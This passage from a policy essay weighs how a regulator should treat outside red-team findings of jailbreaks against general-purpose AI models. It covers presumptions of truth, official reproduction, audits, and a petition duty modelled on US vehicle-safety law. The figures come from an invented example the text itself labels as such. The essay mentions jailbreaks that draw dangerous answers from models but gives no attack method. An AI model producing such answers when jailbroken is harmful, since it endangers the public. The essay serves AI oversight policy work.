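A regulator could give an outside finding the same weight as one from its own inspectors. This suits someone who fears one catastrophe more than many mistakes. The developer has the model and the records, so the regulator could presume that the report is true and leave the developer to disprove it. Developers would then gain nothing by stalling. But with the invented numbers, a regulator that restricted every model with a bare jailbreak would restrict 540 acceptable models to catch 90 risky ones. Competitors and security vendors could also use the presumption to harm developers with little effort. The presumption would be fairer if it applied only to developers that refused to answer questions.

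A more cautious regulator could ignore a finding until a government laboratory had reproduced it. This would protect developers from forged transcripts and careless grading, and give courts evidence from a body with no commercial interest. It also reflects a respectable principle. Casper and colleagues quote 17 researchers who argued in 2024 that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy". That principle applies to an order to withdraw a model, but not to a letter asking for test records, because the letter isn't a committal step.

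Official reproduction also requires staff. If the laboratory could check only 60 of the 630 jailbreaks in the table and picked them at random, it would confirm about nine, of which about five would concern risky models. About 45 other risky models with equally good evidence against them would still be waiting for a check. Casper and colleagues quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay". That description fits when findings are never re-tested, though it is too harsh when a re-test takes two weeks.

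Using outside findings only as leads avoids much of this trouble, since a mistaken report would lead to nothing worse for the developer than some correspondence. Doubts about red-teaming support this policy. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which draws on work at Microsoft, acknowledges "many open questions" about how to red-team. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* calls red-teaming a small part of the tools that AI safety needs. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer and Sinha, 2024) reviews recent exercises and research and concludes that treating red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater".

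That criticism is much more damaging to a developer that cites a clean red-team result as proof of safety than to someone who has found a failure. A strict policy of treating findings only as leads would also waste good evidence. Even if two laboratories had obtained the dangerous answers and the developer's own logs confirmed them, the regulator would have to start again, perhaps after a patch had made the attack impossible to repeat.

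The remaining policy is to rely on commissioned auditors, as Brundage and colleagues would prefer for most judgements about a developer's safety. Auditors with deep access can read internal test results and interview staff, so they can establish what the company did. Their work is therefore much better evidence for a fine than any number of jailbreaks. But they usually examine what their contract covers, at a time the company knows about. Volkswagen's cars passed their scheduled emissions tests for years. Some contributors to the Brundage paper also have an interest in audits, since they work for METR and Apollo Research, which test models for developers.

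Audits and outside findings work best together. A regulator can set its starting belief from an audit and update it when a finding arrives. If a thorough audit had reduced that belief from 10 to 2 per cent, even a verified finding would raise it only to 17 per cent. That would justify a re-test and close questioning of the auditor, but not urgent limits.

None of the four policies is right for every step. The regulator can use the university team's report as a lead today, but before imposing urgent limits, it should normally wait for a reproduction, or for the developer's logs if a patch has made reproduction impossible.

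### A duty to answer

A regulator can adopt sensible thresholds and still leave a report unread. US vehicle-safety law addresses this problem in section 30162 of Title 49 of the US Code, which lets any interested person petition the government to begin a proceeding about a suspected safety defect. The petition must set out the facts and describe the order requested. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration must grant or deny each petition within 120 days and publish its reasons for any denial.

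In 2019 Brian Sparks, an investor who was short-selling Tesla's shares, petitioned the agency about reports that the company's cars had suddenly accelerated. The agency examined the crashes and denied the petition in January 2021, concluding that drivers had pressed the wrong pedal. It judged the claim on the evidence despite the petitioner's financial interest, and Tesla got a public answer to a damaging accusation. But the answer took more than a year, and a petitioner who disagrees has little recourse because a federal appeals court held in 1988 that courts can't review such denials.

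The EU could give researchers a similar right for general-purpose models. It could require petitioners to supply their exact prompts, the number of attempts, an independent expert's opinion and a successful reproduction by a second team, which would keep the work manageable for a small office. In the invented example, 95 of the 630 jailbreaks would qualify. If they all arrived in one year, the AI Office would have to answer about two a week, and roughly half would concern risky models.

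The Office would keep the prompts and the dangerous answers sealed and publish only its decision and reasons. A developer could advertise a refusal to pursue a finding as proof that its model was safe, so each refusal should state whether the attack failed, the answers were harmless, or the Office had more urgent work. Regulators may dislike admitting the last reason in public, but doing so would show legislators how many credible warnings the Office lacked the staff to pursue.
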